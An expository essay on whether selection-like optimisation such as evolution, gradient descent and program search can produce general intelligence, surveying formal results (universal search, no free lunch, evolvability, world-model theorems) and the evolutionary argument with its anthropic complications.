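# Whether general intelligence can emerge from selection-like optimisation, and whether weaker systems count as general

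## What selection-like optimisation and general intelligence mean

General intelligence is the ability to cope with a wide range of tasks and situations, including ones that a system's past did not prepare it for. Humans are the standard example. Selection-like optimisation is any process that generates variants or adjustments of a system and keeps those that score better. Natural selection works this way. The training of neural networks, the webs of simple computing units behind today's chatbots, does too, with some important differences. Nobody designs the resulting abilities in either case.

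One question is whether selection-like optimisation can produce general intelligence. Another is whether systems that are broad but limited, such as a crow or an early chatbot, already count as general. The answer to the second question determines how much evidence there is on the first. Here, a system is weakly general if it has broad competence but falls short of skilled humans in level, reliability or learning. If weakly general systems count, then selection-like optimisation has produced general systems many times, in various animals and in a long series of trained networks, and researchers can compare them to look for what they share. If only human-level breadth counts, biology offers one example, which makes it hard to tell whether the outcome was likely or a fluke. The argument that engineers can repeat what evolution did with brains relies heavily on that example. The answer to the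 first question also affects how much the second matters, since anyone who expects more of the same optimisation to bring a weakly general system to human level has less reason to care exactly where the line falls.

### Generate, score, keep

The basic loop of selection-like optimisation generates variants, scores them, and keeps the better ones. In a simple example, the variants are strings of six bits, and a string's score is the number of positions at which it matches the target 110101. The loop starts with four random strings. In each generation, it keeps the two best, copies each of them once, and flips one randomly chosen bit in each copy.

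| | Strings, with scores | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 010011 (3), 100100 (4), 011000 (2), 101110 (2) | 2.75 | 4 |
| Generation 1 | 010011 (3), 100100 (4), 010001 (4), 101100 (3) | 3.5 | 4 |
| Generation 2 | 100100 (4), 010001 (4), 110100 (5), 000001 (3) | 4.0 | 5 |

Of the four flips, two raised the score and two lowered it. The average still rose because each round begins by discarding the two lowest scorers. A chance flip of the last bit in 110100 would now produce the target. The bits to flip are chosen without reference to the target, which affects the process only through the score.

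Keeping partial successes can greatly speed up a search. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) analyses a puzzle that the biologist Richard Dawkins made famous, presented as a lock with 23 letter wheels that must spell METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Spinning every wheel afresh once a second would take about 10<sup>25</sup> years on average. Holding each wheel once it shows the right letter cuts that to about ten minutes, even if the letters must be found in order from left to right. Adding searchers helps far less. A billion of them, making a billion random guesses each, could expect to hit a phrase of about 12 letters.

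Arthur's lock has no population and nothing in it reproduces, so it is not an example of natural selection as biologists usually define it. Their standard conditions, which Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, are that individuals vary, that the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and that offspring resemble their parents. Arthur loosens these to variation, differences in how long states persist, and enough memory for gains to carry over. The looser conditions still exclude random guessing, because it has no memory, and a sieve that sorts gravel, because it never makes new gravel.

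Both toy examples make the loop look more effective than it is, though, because they have a fixed target and a score that gives credit for partial success. Evolution has no target, and partial successes have to survive in their own right. Arthur illustrates the difficulty with a word ladder, in which HEAD must become TAIL one letter at a time and every step must be a real word. This requirement can make the path very long or block it completely. The loop doesn't guarantee that there is a passable path to general intelligence.

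### Five processes that fit the loop

| Process | What varies | Where variants come from | Candidates at once | What supplies the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Heritable traits | Blind mutation and recombination | A population | Survival and reproduction |
| Evolutionary algorithms | Bit strings, designs, network weights | Blind mutation and recombination, in software | Usually a population | A fitness function that a programmer wrote |
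| Gradient descent | Network weights | A calculated step that lowers the error | One | Measured error on training data |
| Reinforcement learning | A rule for choosing actions | Partly random tries, then a directed adjustment | Usually one | Reward from the environment, often delayed |
| Program search | Computer code | Random edits, or edits by a language model | Usually a population | Results of running the code |

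Program search is the least familiar of these, but it has had practical successes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 system that evolved faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and improved circuits in production chips.

Gradient descent is the one whose membership people dispute, and it matters most, since it trains nearly all modern networks. A network's weights are the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Training measures the network's error on some examples (the loss, L), works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce it, and moves all the weights a little that way:

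s → s − η∇L

Here s is the list of weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. There is only one candidate, and its variation is directed, not blind. Arthur still counts the method as cumulative selection and compares it to selective breeding, where a breeder steers which variants arise.

The case for including it is partly mathematical. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods in one form:

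Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

In Frank's law, the change in a system's parameters or traits is Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where f is a push towards better performance, M is a matrix that rescales that push, b is a bias term such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M describes how much traits vary, and vary together, across the population. In plain gradient descent, it is a constant. A population's average trait therefore moves along the slope of fitness even though individual mutations aren't directed towards higher fitness. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) accordingly treats the label "gradient-free" for evolution as an artefact of one computing tradition. But Frank acknowledges that the law is, to begin with, a notation for dividing change into parts. It doesn't measure how far each process gets or what resources it uses.

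Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) show in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that blind variation with selection can imitate gradient descent. They take a single network, add a small random number to every weight, and accept the change with probability min(1, e<sup>−βΔU</sup>), where ΔU is the resulting change in the loss and β sets how strictly the rule rejects changes that increase the loss. In the limit of small mutations, and averaged over many runs, the weights follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. Simulations showed a similar match for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks. The process is slow when mutations are small, because the learning rate shrinks with the square of their size, and individual runs are noisy. The equivalence covers only this simplest scheme, and Whitelam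 and colleagues say that it does not extend to methods that mutate a network's wiring or evolve populations of communicating networks.

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, put the opposing view. On their reading, the variation in gradient descent is the random weights a network starts with. Training amplifies the useful patterns in those weights and suppresses the rest, but has no mechanism for generating new variation on top of what the network has already learned. That would make it closer to Arthur's sieve than to evolution. The disagreement is mostly about whether each small update counts as a new variant. The broad definition used here counts it as one by stipulation, because it includes "adjustments". But the definition doesn't justify applying a result from one process to another, since a finding about blind mutation in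 populations may not hold for directed steps on a single network, or vice versa.

### Selection, control and design

Selection-like optimisation is usually contrasted with deliberate design. An engineer knows what each girder of a bridge is for before the bridge is built. A process that only scores candidates does not require this knowledge, and it can produce a system that works for reasons nobody can explain.

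In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski draws a related distinction between selection and control processes. A selection process can try a candidate, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final output matters. A control process gets only one path, so every decision counts and the alternatives exist only as counterfactuals. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and moves its fins but cannot go back and fly the approach again.

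Design combines selection and control. An engineer with one bridge to build faces a control problem, and solves it by searching among imagined bridges, which is selection. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) similarly describes a bottle cap as the product of a human search through possible tools. Designers differ from evolution largely in where they test candidates. A designer tests them in a model of the world, so the quality of the search is limited by the quality of the model, whereas evolution has to build every candidate and test it in the world itself. Training a robot's controller in a physics simulator, another of Demski's cases, falls between the two.

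Demski doubts that the line between selection and control is sharp. One candidate definition is that selection happens offline, where early failures do no harm, while control happens live. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it is clearly selection but happens live. Demski ends the essay "somewhat confused" about the distinction. It is still useful, because selection often produces controllers. For example, evolution is a selection process that produced crows, and a crow is a controller with only one life.

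### The outer process and the system it produces

The outer process is the optimisation that produces a system, such as evolution or a training run. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the base optimizer. The finished system may do its own thinking or learning, which can differ from the outer process in almost every respect. They call the system a mesa-optimizer if it searches internally for options that score well by some standard. Most organisms don't do this, and Hubinger and colleagues describe a plant as following rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance. Humans plan, so they can do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers, or deciding against having children, which scores very badly on reproductive fitness.

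The outer and inner levels can learn at different speeds. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a common arrangement in which a slow, wasteful outer loop, scored by death or bankruptcy, trains a fast inner learner that needs far less experience but may be misguided. Language models have a version of this. Training changes their weights over an enormous number of examples. Afterwards, with the weights frozen, a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the inner procedure may have a different learning rate or way of updating from the outer one. Because the outer process used the millions of years behind a brain, or the vast amount of text behind a chatbot, these don't by themselves show that the resulting system learns slowly.

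Whether a task is new also depends on which of the two levels is considered. A puzzle can be new to the system, which has to work out the rule from the examples in front of it, even though the outer process has trained it on that family of puzzles thousands of times. *From Frege to chatGPT* describes such an experiment. Anyone who says a system can handle tasks it was not prepared for has to specify which kind of preparation they mean. A general-purpose outer process also does not guarantee a general system, since gradient descent can train a network that only reads postcodes.

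### Breadth and level

Generality is the breadth of tasks and situations a system can handle, and performance level is how well it handles them. Musser illustrates the difference in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), describing a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as barely articulate but general. The calculator is better than any person at long division, but it can only do arithmetic. An early language model would attempt a poem, a translation or a legal question, and do most of them poorly.

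Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) built a grid on these two dimensions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 as general but only "emerging", meaning about equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. The next level, "competent", requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots reached this level for short essays and simple coding, but not for most other tasks.

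The two dimensions are less independent than they appear in the grid. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, so measuring breadth requires choosing a level first. The 2023 chatbots look broad when the target is an unskilled adult's performance, but they match the median professional in only a handful of skills. The grid also has just two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), as summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees of it.

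The term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has had this ambiguity from the start. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. There it meant systems that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, without explicitly requiring human-level performance. A forecaster has to pick a threshold before estimating a date, and then judge whether more of the same optimisation can reach it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, conclude that differing definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts,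 but substantial disagreement remains among people who share a definition and look at the same data.

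## What formal results say about search and general ability

Computer scientists have proved several theorems that bear on whether search or selection can produce a general system, and on what such a system would have to contain. The broadest guarantee is that search can solve any problem whose answers are easy to check, provided that some program solves it and there is no time limit.

### Universal search

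Universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed in 1973, runs every possible program side by side. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, explains the idea using two algorithms that both solve a problem, when nobody knows which is faster. Running them side by side, each at half speed, takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

Programs are strings of bits, and universal search gives a program p that is l(p) bits long a fraction 2<sup>−l(p)</sup> of the computing time. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. These fractions add up to no more than 1, as long as no valid program is the beginning of a longer one. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it, and it stops at the first answer that passes. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined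 Problems*, gives the limit on the total time:

search time ≤ 2<sup>l(p)</sup> × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

The proof is short. A program that gets only a fraction 2<sup>−l(p)</sup> of the machine's time takes 2<sup>l(p)</sup> times as long to finish. An ordinary computer has to run the programs in turns, with a time limit that doubles each round. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a factor of 2<sup>l(p)+1</sup> for this version. As *The New AI* points out, the factor stays the same however large the problem gets, which is why theorists call the method asymptotically optimal.

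The factor is also too large for the search to be practical. If a program for general intelligence were only 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, universal search would be slower than that program by a factor of 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. A computer that had carried out 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> steps, enough to reach programs of about 118 bits, or 15 characters, and only those that finish in a single step. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, mention an image classifier, close to the best of its time, that fits into 280 characters of code. Even without counting the large software library it relies on, the factor would be about 10<sup>674</sup>.

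Hutter removed the factor. His algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, plus a fixed delay. But the delay grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so this version is no more practical.

Universal search also needs a quick way to check answers, and Hutter lists reinforcement learning among the problems that cannot be framed to allow one. General intelligence seems at least as hard to frame this way, because inspecting one output cannot confirm it. The check would have to cover many tasks, including unforeseen ones.

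Evidence is not the bottleneck, though. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard bound on how far a program's error rate on new examples can exceed its error rate on the n examples used to choose it. For a program of K bits, with confidence 1 − δ, the excess is at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, this comes to about 6 percentage points for a 1,000-bit program. A modest test could therefore pick a good program out of about 10<sup>301</sup> candidates, if anyone could run them all. Since nobody can, a practical search has to choose which candidates to try next based on the scores of those it has already tried.

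### No free lunch

The best-known result in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) is that using earlier scores to guide a search does not help when performance is averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm's gains on one class of problems are offset by its losses on the rest.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible problems. One searcher always tries A and then B. Another tries A, then tries B if A scored 1 and C if A scored 0. After two tries, each has found a 1 in six of the eight problems. The second searcher's rule doesn't help, because an untried candidate scores 1 in half of the problems whatever A scored. The general proof also relies on the fact that, across all problems, the scores seen so far carry no information about the others. A searcher that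 moves towards better scores therefore does no better on average than one that moves towards worse scores, provided that neither tries the same candidate twice. In Wolpert's 1996 version for learning, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all yes-or-no classification problems.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are very different from a uniform random sample of all possible problems. If they were such a sample, natural selection would do no better than random search. Goldblum and colleagues measure the structure in a dataset by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Short programs are scarce, so very few datasets have one. At most one string of bits in about 540 million can be shortened by 30 bits or more. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which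 no method can learn. When they used trained networks to compress the labels in several real image and tabular datasets, the labels in most of the datasets compressed to a far smaller size than random labels could have.

Structure in the world helps a search method only if the method favours that structure, and neural networks seem to. Goldblum and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller ones did. Untrained networks with random weights also produced simple, repetitive sequences more often than chance would. The team also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition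 networks on them. These networks are built to treat neighbouring pixels as related, which makes no sense for a table. They still did well on new data, and their bias towards simple solutions accounted for nearly all of their success.

This evidence is subject to selection bias, because people mostly collect datasets where they expect to find a pattern. But the objection to the no-free-lunch theorems holds even if some problems are not simple, as long as the problems that organisms and machines meet are far from uniformly random, which is hard to dispute. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about how to build models. The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence builds in a similar preference for simplicity by giving simple environments more weight. Without some such restriction, no system could be general, and arguments that even humans are not general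 often start from this point.

Because of the theorem, anyone who argues that selection can produce general intelligence still has to specify what structure the search exploits, since the scoring loop alone does not supply it. Goldblum and colleagues attribute good generalisation mostly to a network's architecture, which can make simple solutions easy to reach, and much less to the optimisation method. They also note that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, use a limited amount of computation on each input, which rules out many short algorithms that would generalise well. Two selection processes that run equally long could therefore produce very different results, depending on the structure available to them.

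### What selection on a total score can learn

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which abilities selection can produce with realistic populations and in realistic time. In his model, an organism faces n conditions that are each on or off, and for every combination x there is a best response f(x), written as +1 or −1. The organism's current rule r gains a point when it agrees with f and loses one when it does not. If D(x) is how often each combination occurs, the average score is

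Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

In each generation, the process tries a limited number of mutants on a limited number of experiences. If any mutant does noticeably better, the process adopts one that does. Otherwise it adopts one that does about equally well or makes no change. Selection uses only each mutant's total score, with no information about which experiences went badly. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process can get as close as desired to any target in the class, from any starting point, with resources that grow only polynomially (like n² rather than 2<sup>n</sup>) as the number of conditions or the required accuracy increases.

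The table shows the scores for two targets that depend on three conditions, assuming all combinations are equally common. In each case, the rule has the same form as the target but starts with none of the right conditions.

| Conditions in the current rule | Score if the target is "all three are on" | Score if the target is "an odd number are on" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.75 | 0 |
| First | 0.25 | 0 |
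| First and second | 0.75 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

With the first target, every correct addition raises the score immediately. Even a mistake can help. Adding an irrelevant fourth condition to the empty rule raises its score from −0.75 to 0, and a later mutation can remove the condition. Valiant proved that rules of this form ("all of these are on") are evolvable when all combinations are equally common, and that the number of generations grows only slightly faster than n. The number of experiences used in the proof is polynomial but can still be large, since it grows with the sixth power of n, though evolution may need far fewer.

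The second target is a parity function. Every wrong parity rule scores exactly 0, even one that is a single mutation away from being right, so selection cannot favour rules that are closer to the target. Either the population or the number of generations would have to grow exponentially with n. Parity is easy to learn from individual cases, because each case gives an equation and ordinary algebra solves the set. Selection cannot use this method because it receives only a total score.

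Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if a learner can acquire it through correlational statistical queries. Such a learner can obtain the approximate correlation between the target and any function it chooses, but it has no access to labelled examples. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) outlines the proof. One direction is immediate, because a mutant's performance is itself a correlation with the target. For the other direction, Feldman built an evolutionary algorithm whose mutations and selections simulate the learner's queries and the answers to them. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) shows that the equivalence also holds when the target slowly changes.

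Feldman's result suggests that selection can do more than hill-climbing, since selection can carry out any strategy that such a learner could use. But the construction depends on a mutation scheme designed for the purpose, and real genomes may have nothing like it. The class of evolvable functions is also quite small. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) reports that if nothing is known about how often each combination of conditions occurs, linear separators (weighted votes compared with a threshold) are not evolvable, even to a weak approximation. However, linear separators that keep a clear margin between the two answers are evolvable if responses come in degrees and the score penalises large errors more than small ones.

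None of this rules out selection producing general intelligence. Valiant's limits apply to a single phase of evolution with a single target, and he suggests evolution went through a long series of phases. Simple rules evolve first, their outputs become the inputs of new rules, and this process can build circuits of any complexity "as long as each layer is on its own beneficial". The product of selection can also learn in ways that selection cannot. A person with a pencil can work out an unknown parity function from a list of cases, although evolution could not have wired that function into the brain. Selection could therefore produce general intelligence by producing a good learner. Valiant's theory does not show that a good learner is evolvable, and he describes the match between the environment and the results of earlier phases as serendipitous.

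### Small mutations and gradient descent

Gradient descent uses more information than a total score because it calculates its steps from individual examples, so Valiant's limits do not automatically apply to it. Whitelam and colleagues, who proved that small random mutations can imitate gradient descent, show that in one regime this extra information makes no difference to the average path.

The idea is that about half of all small mutations raise a network's loss and half lower it. If the process accepts all those that lower the loss and rejects some of those that raise it, the accepted mutations point straight down the slope on average. Under the strictest rule, which rejects every mutation that raises the loss U, the average change in the weights for each mutation tried is

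−(σ / √(2π)) × ∇U / |∇U|

where σ is the typical size of a mutation and ∇U is the slope. Dividing by |∇U| means that the average step is equally long on steep and gentle slopes. Machine-learning engineers use a similar correction, gradient clipping, to keep training stable.

Whitelam and colleagues tested this on networks that had to learn a sine curve. In a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent, though the largest weights differed somewhat. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. With somewhat larger mutations, a network still learns but follows a different path from gradient descent. Beyond a certain mutation size, it learns nothing in any reasonable time.

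Mutation and gradient descent can follow the same average path but need different amounts of computation. By the formulas of Whitelam and colleagues, the useful part of the strict rule's average step is about 0.4σ long regardless of the number of weights, while the random part is about σ√(N/2) long for a network with N weights. The random part is thus about 150 times longer than the useful part in the network with 7,489 weights, and nearly two million times longer in a network with a trillion. This partly explains why engineers use gradient descent for large networks. It also limits how much the correspondence supports an argument from evolution to machine learning. If small mutations reach some ability, gradient descent on the same network and the same loss should usually reach it too, with much less computation. But natural selection works on whole populations and also changes the wiring,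 and the proof does not cover either of these.

With small mutations and the strict rule, both methods can also get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global minimum. A looser rule would let them escape eventually, but the proof gives no upper bound on how long that takes.

### What a general agent has to know

Other theorems concern what a finished system must contain. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents that pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of the world. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could simply react to it.

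Their world has a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and faces fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then the charging station, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A competent agent's choices then reveal the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error of the estimate P̂ is at most

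|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability P. Its goal is to push the door a fixed number of times and correctly predict whether it will open at most r times or more than r times. Its first action commits it to one prediction. A competent robot bets on "more than r" when r is low and "at most r" when r is high. As r increases, it switches near the median number of openings, and that number divided by the number of pushes is close to P. An observer can therefore estimate P from where the robot switches, so the robot's behaviour must contain that information.

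For a door that opens 30% of the time, a perfect agent with goals of 101 steps reveals the probability to within about 0.065. An agent that achieves only half of the best possible success rate reveals it to within 0.092 with 101-step goals and 0.009 with 10,001-step goals. Even an unreliable agent therefore needs accurate knowledge to meet this standard on long goals. Rare events are an exception. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the 101-step bound for a perfect agent is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so an agent can be competent by this standard while knowing almost nothing about unlikely disasters.

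The theorem also gives no useful result for agents that care only about the next moment. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without revealing any of the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not how good it is. They also tested the theorem's conditions in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that agents are competent at every goal. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

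Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes several of the assumptions. Richens and colleagues required an agent that never chooses at random, but Cifuentes allows random choices if δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, so meeting a weaker requirement would reveal nothing about the agent. The error still falls with the square root of goal length, but the bound also contains the term ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), which grows without limit as δ approaches ½.

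Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent has to master. The agent only needs to choose between bets on two sequences, such as "the door opens on the next push" and "the door stays shut for the next three pushes". If each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, the chances of these sequences are 0.3 and 0.343, so a perfect agent bets on the second. If the second bet instead requires the door to stay shut for four pushes, its chance drops to 0.240 and the agent switches. These two choices show that the probability of the door opening on a push is between about 0.276 and 0.318. Longer bets narrow the range, and the error now shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the goals.

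The extension to agents that see only part of their world is weaker than it sounds. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states of the world. An agent with unlimited time can achieve them by choosing the better bet and then wandering at random, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked alike could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also be false if agents were penalised for taking too long.

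These theorems use a fairly narrow notion of generality. The agent has to handle new goals in a world that stays the same, whereas general intelligence also includes coping with new situations. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changes in the world requires strictly more knowledge, because the agent has to know what causes what, not only what tends to follow what. They also suggest that an animal that has to make such choices correctly the first time or die would need a world model, which might explain advanced cognition without appeal to complex social life. This would explain why animals need world models, but not how they acquire them.

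### Stored answers and general procedures

The theorem of Richens and colleagues makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside, so it also applies to a giant table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. It therefore doesn't settle whether an agent relies on stored answers or on a general procedure. A simple count of bits suggests that the variety of the agent's tasks can determine which it uses.

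Suppose that storing the solution to one task takes 1,000 bits, and that a general procedure for solving all tasks of the kind takes 1,000,000 bits. With 100 tasks, the stored solutions take 100,000 bits, a tenth of the size of the general procedure. The two are the same size at 1,000 tasks. With 10,000 tasks, the stored solutions take ten million bits, ten times the size of the general procedure. If the procedure also needs a 50-bit description of each task, the crossover point rises only slightly, to about 1,053 tasks. Any process that favours compact systems should therefore favour stored solutions when tasks are few and a general procedure when they are many and varied.

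Goldblum and colleagues prove an inequality with the same shape. If a model p predicts the labels Y of n examples from the inputs X, then the number of bits needed per label satisfies

K(Y|X)/n ≤ (average prediction cost in bits) + (K(p) + 2 log<sub>2</sub> K(p) + c)/n

Here K(p) is the length of the model's shortest description and c is a small constant. The description is counted only once, so its length per example shrinks as the number of examples grows. A large, general model therefore becomes worthwhile when there is enough data for it to explain.

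The argument depends on some pressure towards compactness, such as a limited number of weights or genes, or the preference for simple solutions that Goldblum and colleagues found in networks. This pressure is weaker in a network with room to store every answer. Testing a system on new tasks creates a different pressure, because stored answers don't help there, however easy they are to store. The theorem about world models suggests a further benefit of varied tasks. Its proof uses only a small set of simple goals, but the knowledge needed to achieve them would in principle be enough to plan for any other goal in the same world.

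A more serious difficulty is that there are usually options between pure storage and full generality. Imagine that the 10,000 tasks fall into 100 families, each with its own 20,000-bit procedure. The whole collection takes two million bits, which is a fifth of what storage takes and twice what the general procedure takes. Each specialised procedure also improves performance as soon as it works, whereas the general one may be useless until most of its million bits are in place. A process that advances by small improvements could easily end up with the collection instead of the general procedure. In experiments on task diversity, researchers test whether this happens in practice by varying the number of training tasks and observing when networks stop memorising.

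### The missing theorem

The bit count compares finished systems, so it cannot show that selection would ever move from one to the other. The theorems about world models assume a competent agent, so they cannot show that selection would produce one. Universal search is guaranteed to reach its target eventually, but it takes far too long to be useful. Only the evolvability results prove that selection can reach a target with feasible resources. The targets in the examples above, weighted votes with a clear margin and lists of conditions joined by "and", are far simpler than general intelligence.

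A comparable proof for general intelligence would have to show that, in some realistic environment, a chain of small changes leads from a simple system to a general one, and that each change raises the score or at least does not lower it. Whether such a chain exists depends on the environment, how the score works and the material available to selection. The theorems treat these as assumptions, so evidence about whether the chain exists has to come from selection processes that have been run.

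## Evidence from the evolution of animal and human intelligence

Natural selection has been running on Earth for about four billion years and has produced at least one species with general intelligence. Many people infer that engineers can produce general intelligence too. That inference depends on whether Earth's history was typical or a fluke, which is hard to tell because humans would be here to ask in either case.

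### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Moravec (1976) made an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He argued that if something exists in nature, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes, and intelligent animals likewise show that thinking machines are possible.

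Moravec argues that evolution could get this far because it worked in stages. Suppose a device has 20 parts, each with ten possible forms. Searching every combination would take 10<sup>20</sup> trials. If the device instead consists of five units of four parts, and each unit can be tested separately, 50,000 trials are enough. Evolution built cells, then organs, then animals. But working in stages reduces the search only if every unit is useful before the whole device exists. Valiant's long series of evolutionary phases has the same requirement.

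The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises in 2010. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level artificial intelligence before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split this into two arguments, which share the following steps:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
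2. This shows that such intelligence is "non-hard" to evolve, meaning that it does not take extraordinary luck.

A further claim in the argument from problem difficulty is that anything that was not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, so they will probably manage it before long. In this argument, evolution is evidence about the space of possible algorithms. If a blind search found an algorithm that works, such algorithms cannot be too rare or too well hidden, and engineers may use any method to find one.

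The argument from evolutionary algorithms adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant work of natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom thought this would take too much computation to be feasible without very large gains in efficiency.

The argument from problem difficulty avoids that drawback but needs some reason to think that engineers can match evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of AI research. Too much confidence in engineers also makes the argument pointless, because someone who expects them to solve even problems that blind search can't solve doesn't need evidence from evolution.

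Both arguments fail if human intelligence was extremely hard to evolve and Earth was lucky.

### Observation selection effects

Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life evolve such brains. Under Hard Intelligence, there is no smooth path, and only one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup> evolves them. In both scenarios, everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it has evolved.

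This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds that contain observers get observed. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the physicist Brandon Carter imagines a farmer who is losing wheat to either mice or rats, sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small to catch a rat, the mouse is only weak evidence that mice are eating most of the wheat.

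Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. According to the self-sampling assumption, an observer should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers in some reference class, such as humans or intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom compare them using a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone wakes up in one of these rooms, knowing all this, and then finds that the room number is 10 or lower.

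| | Self-sampling alone | Self-sampling with self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads before seeing the number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Probability of heads after seeing the number | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| Odds of Non-hard against Hard Intelligence, if they start even and the only evidence is that humans exist | Even | 10<sup>1000</sup> to 1 |

With self-sampling alone, the low number favours heads, because everyone has a low number after heads but only 1% of people do after tails. With self-indication, the person starts out favouring tails by 100 to 1, since tails creates a hundred times as many people, and the low number cancels this out.

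The self-indication assumption therefore almost settles the question in favour of the evolutionary argument. Even if the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, it would only reduce odds of 10<sup>1000</sup> to 1 to 10<sup>976</sup> to 1. Shulman and Bostrom add that, because humans evolved late and see no aliens, the assumption may favour intelligence that usually takes billions of years to evolve over intelligence that appears quickly everywhere.

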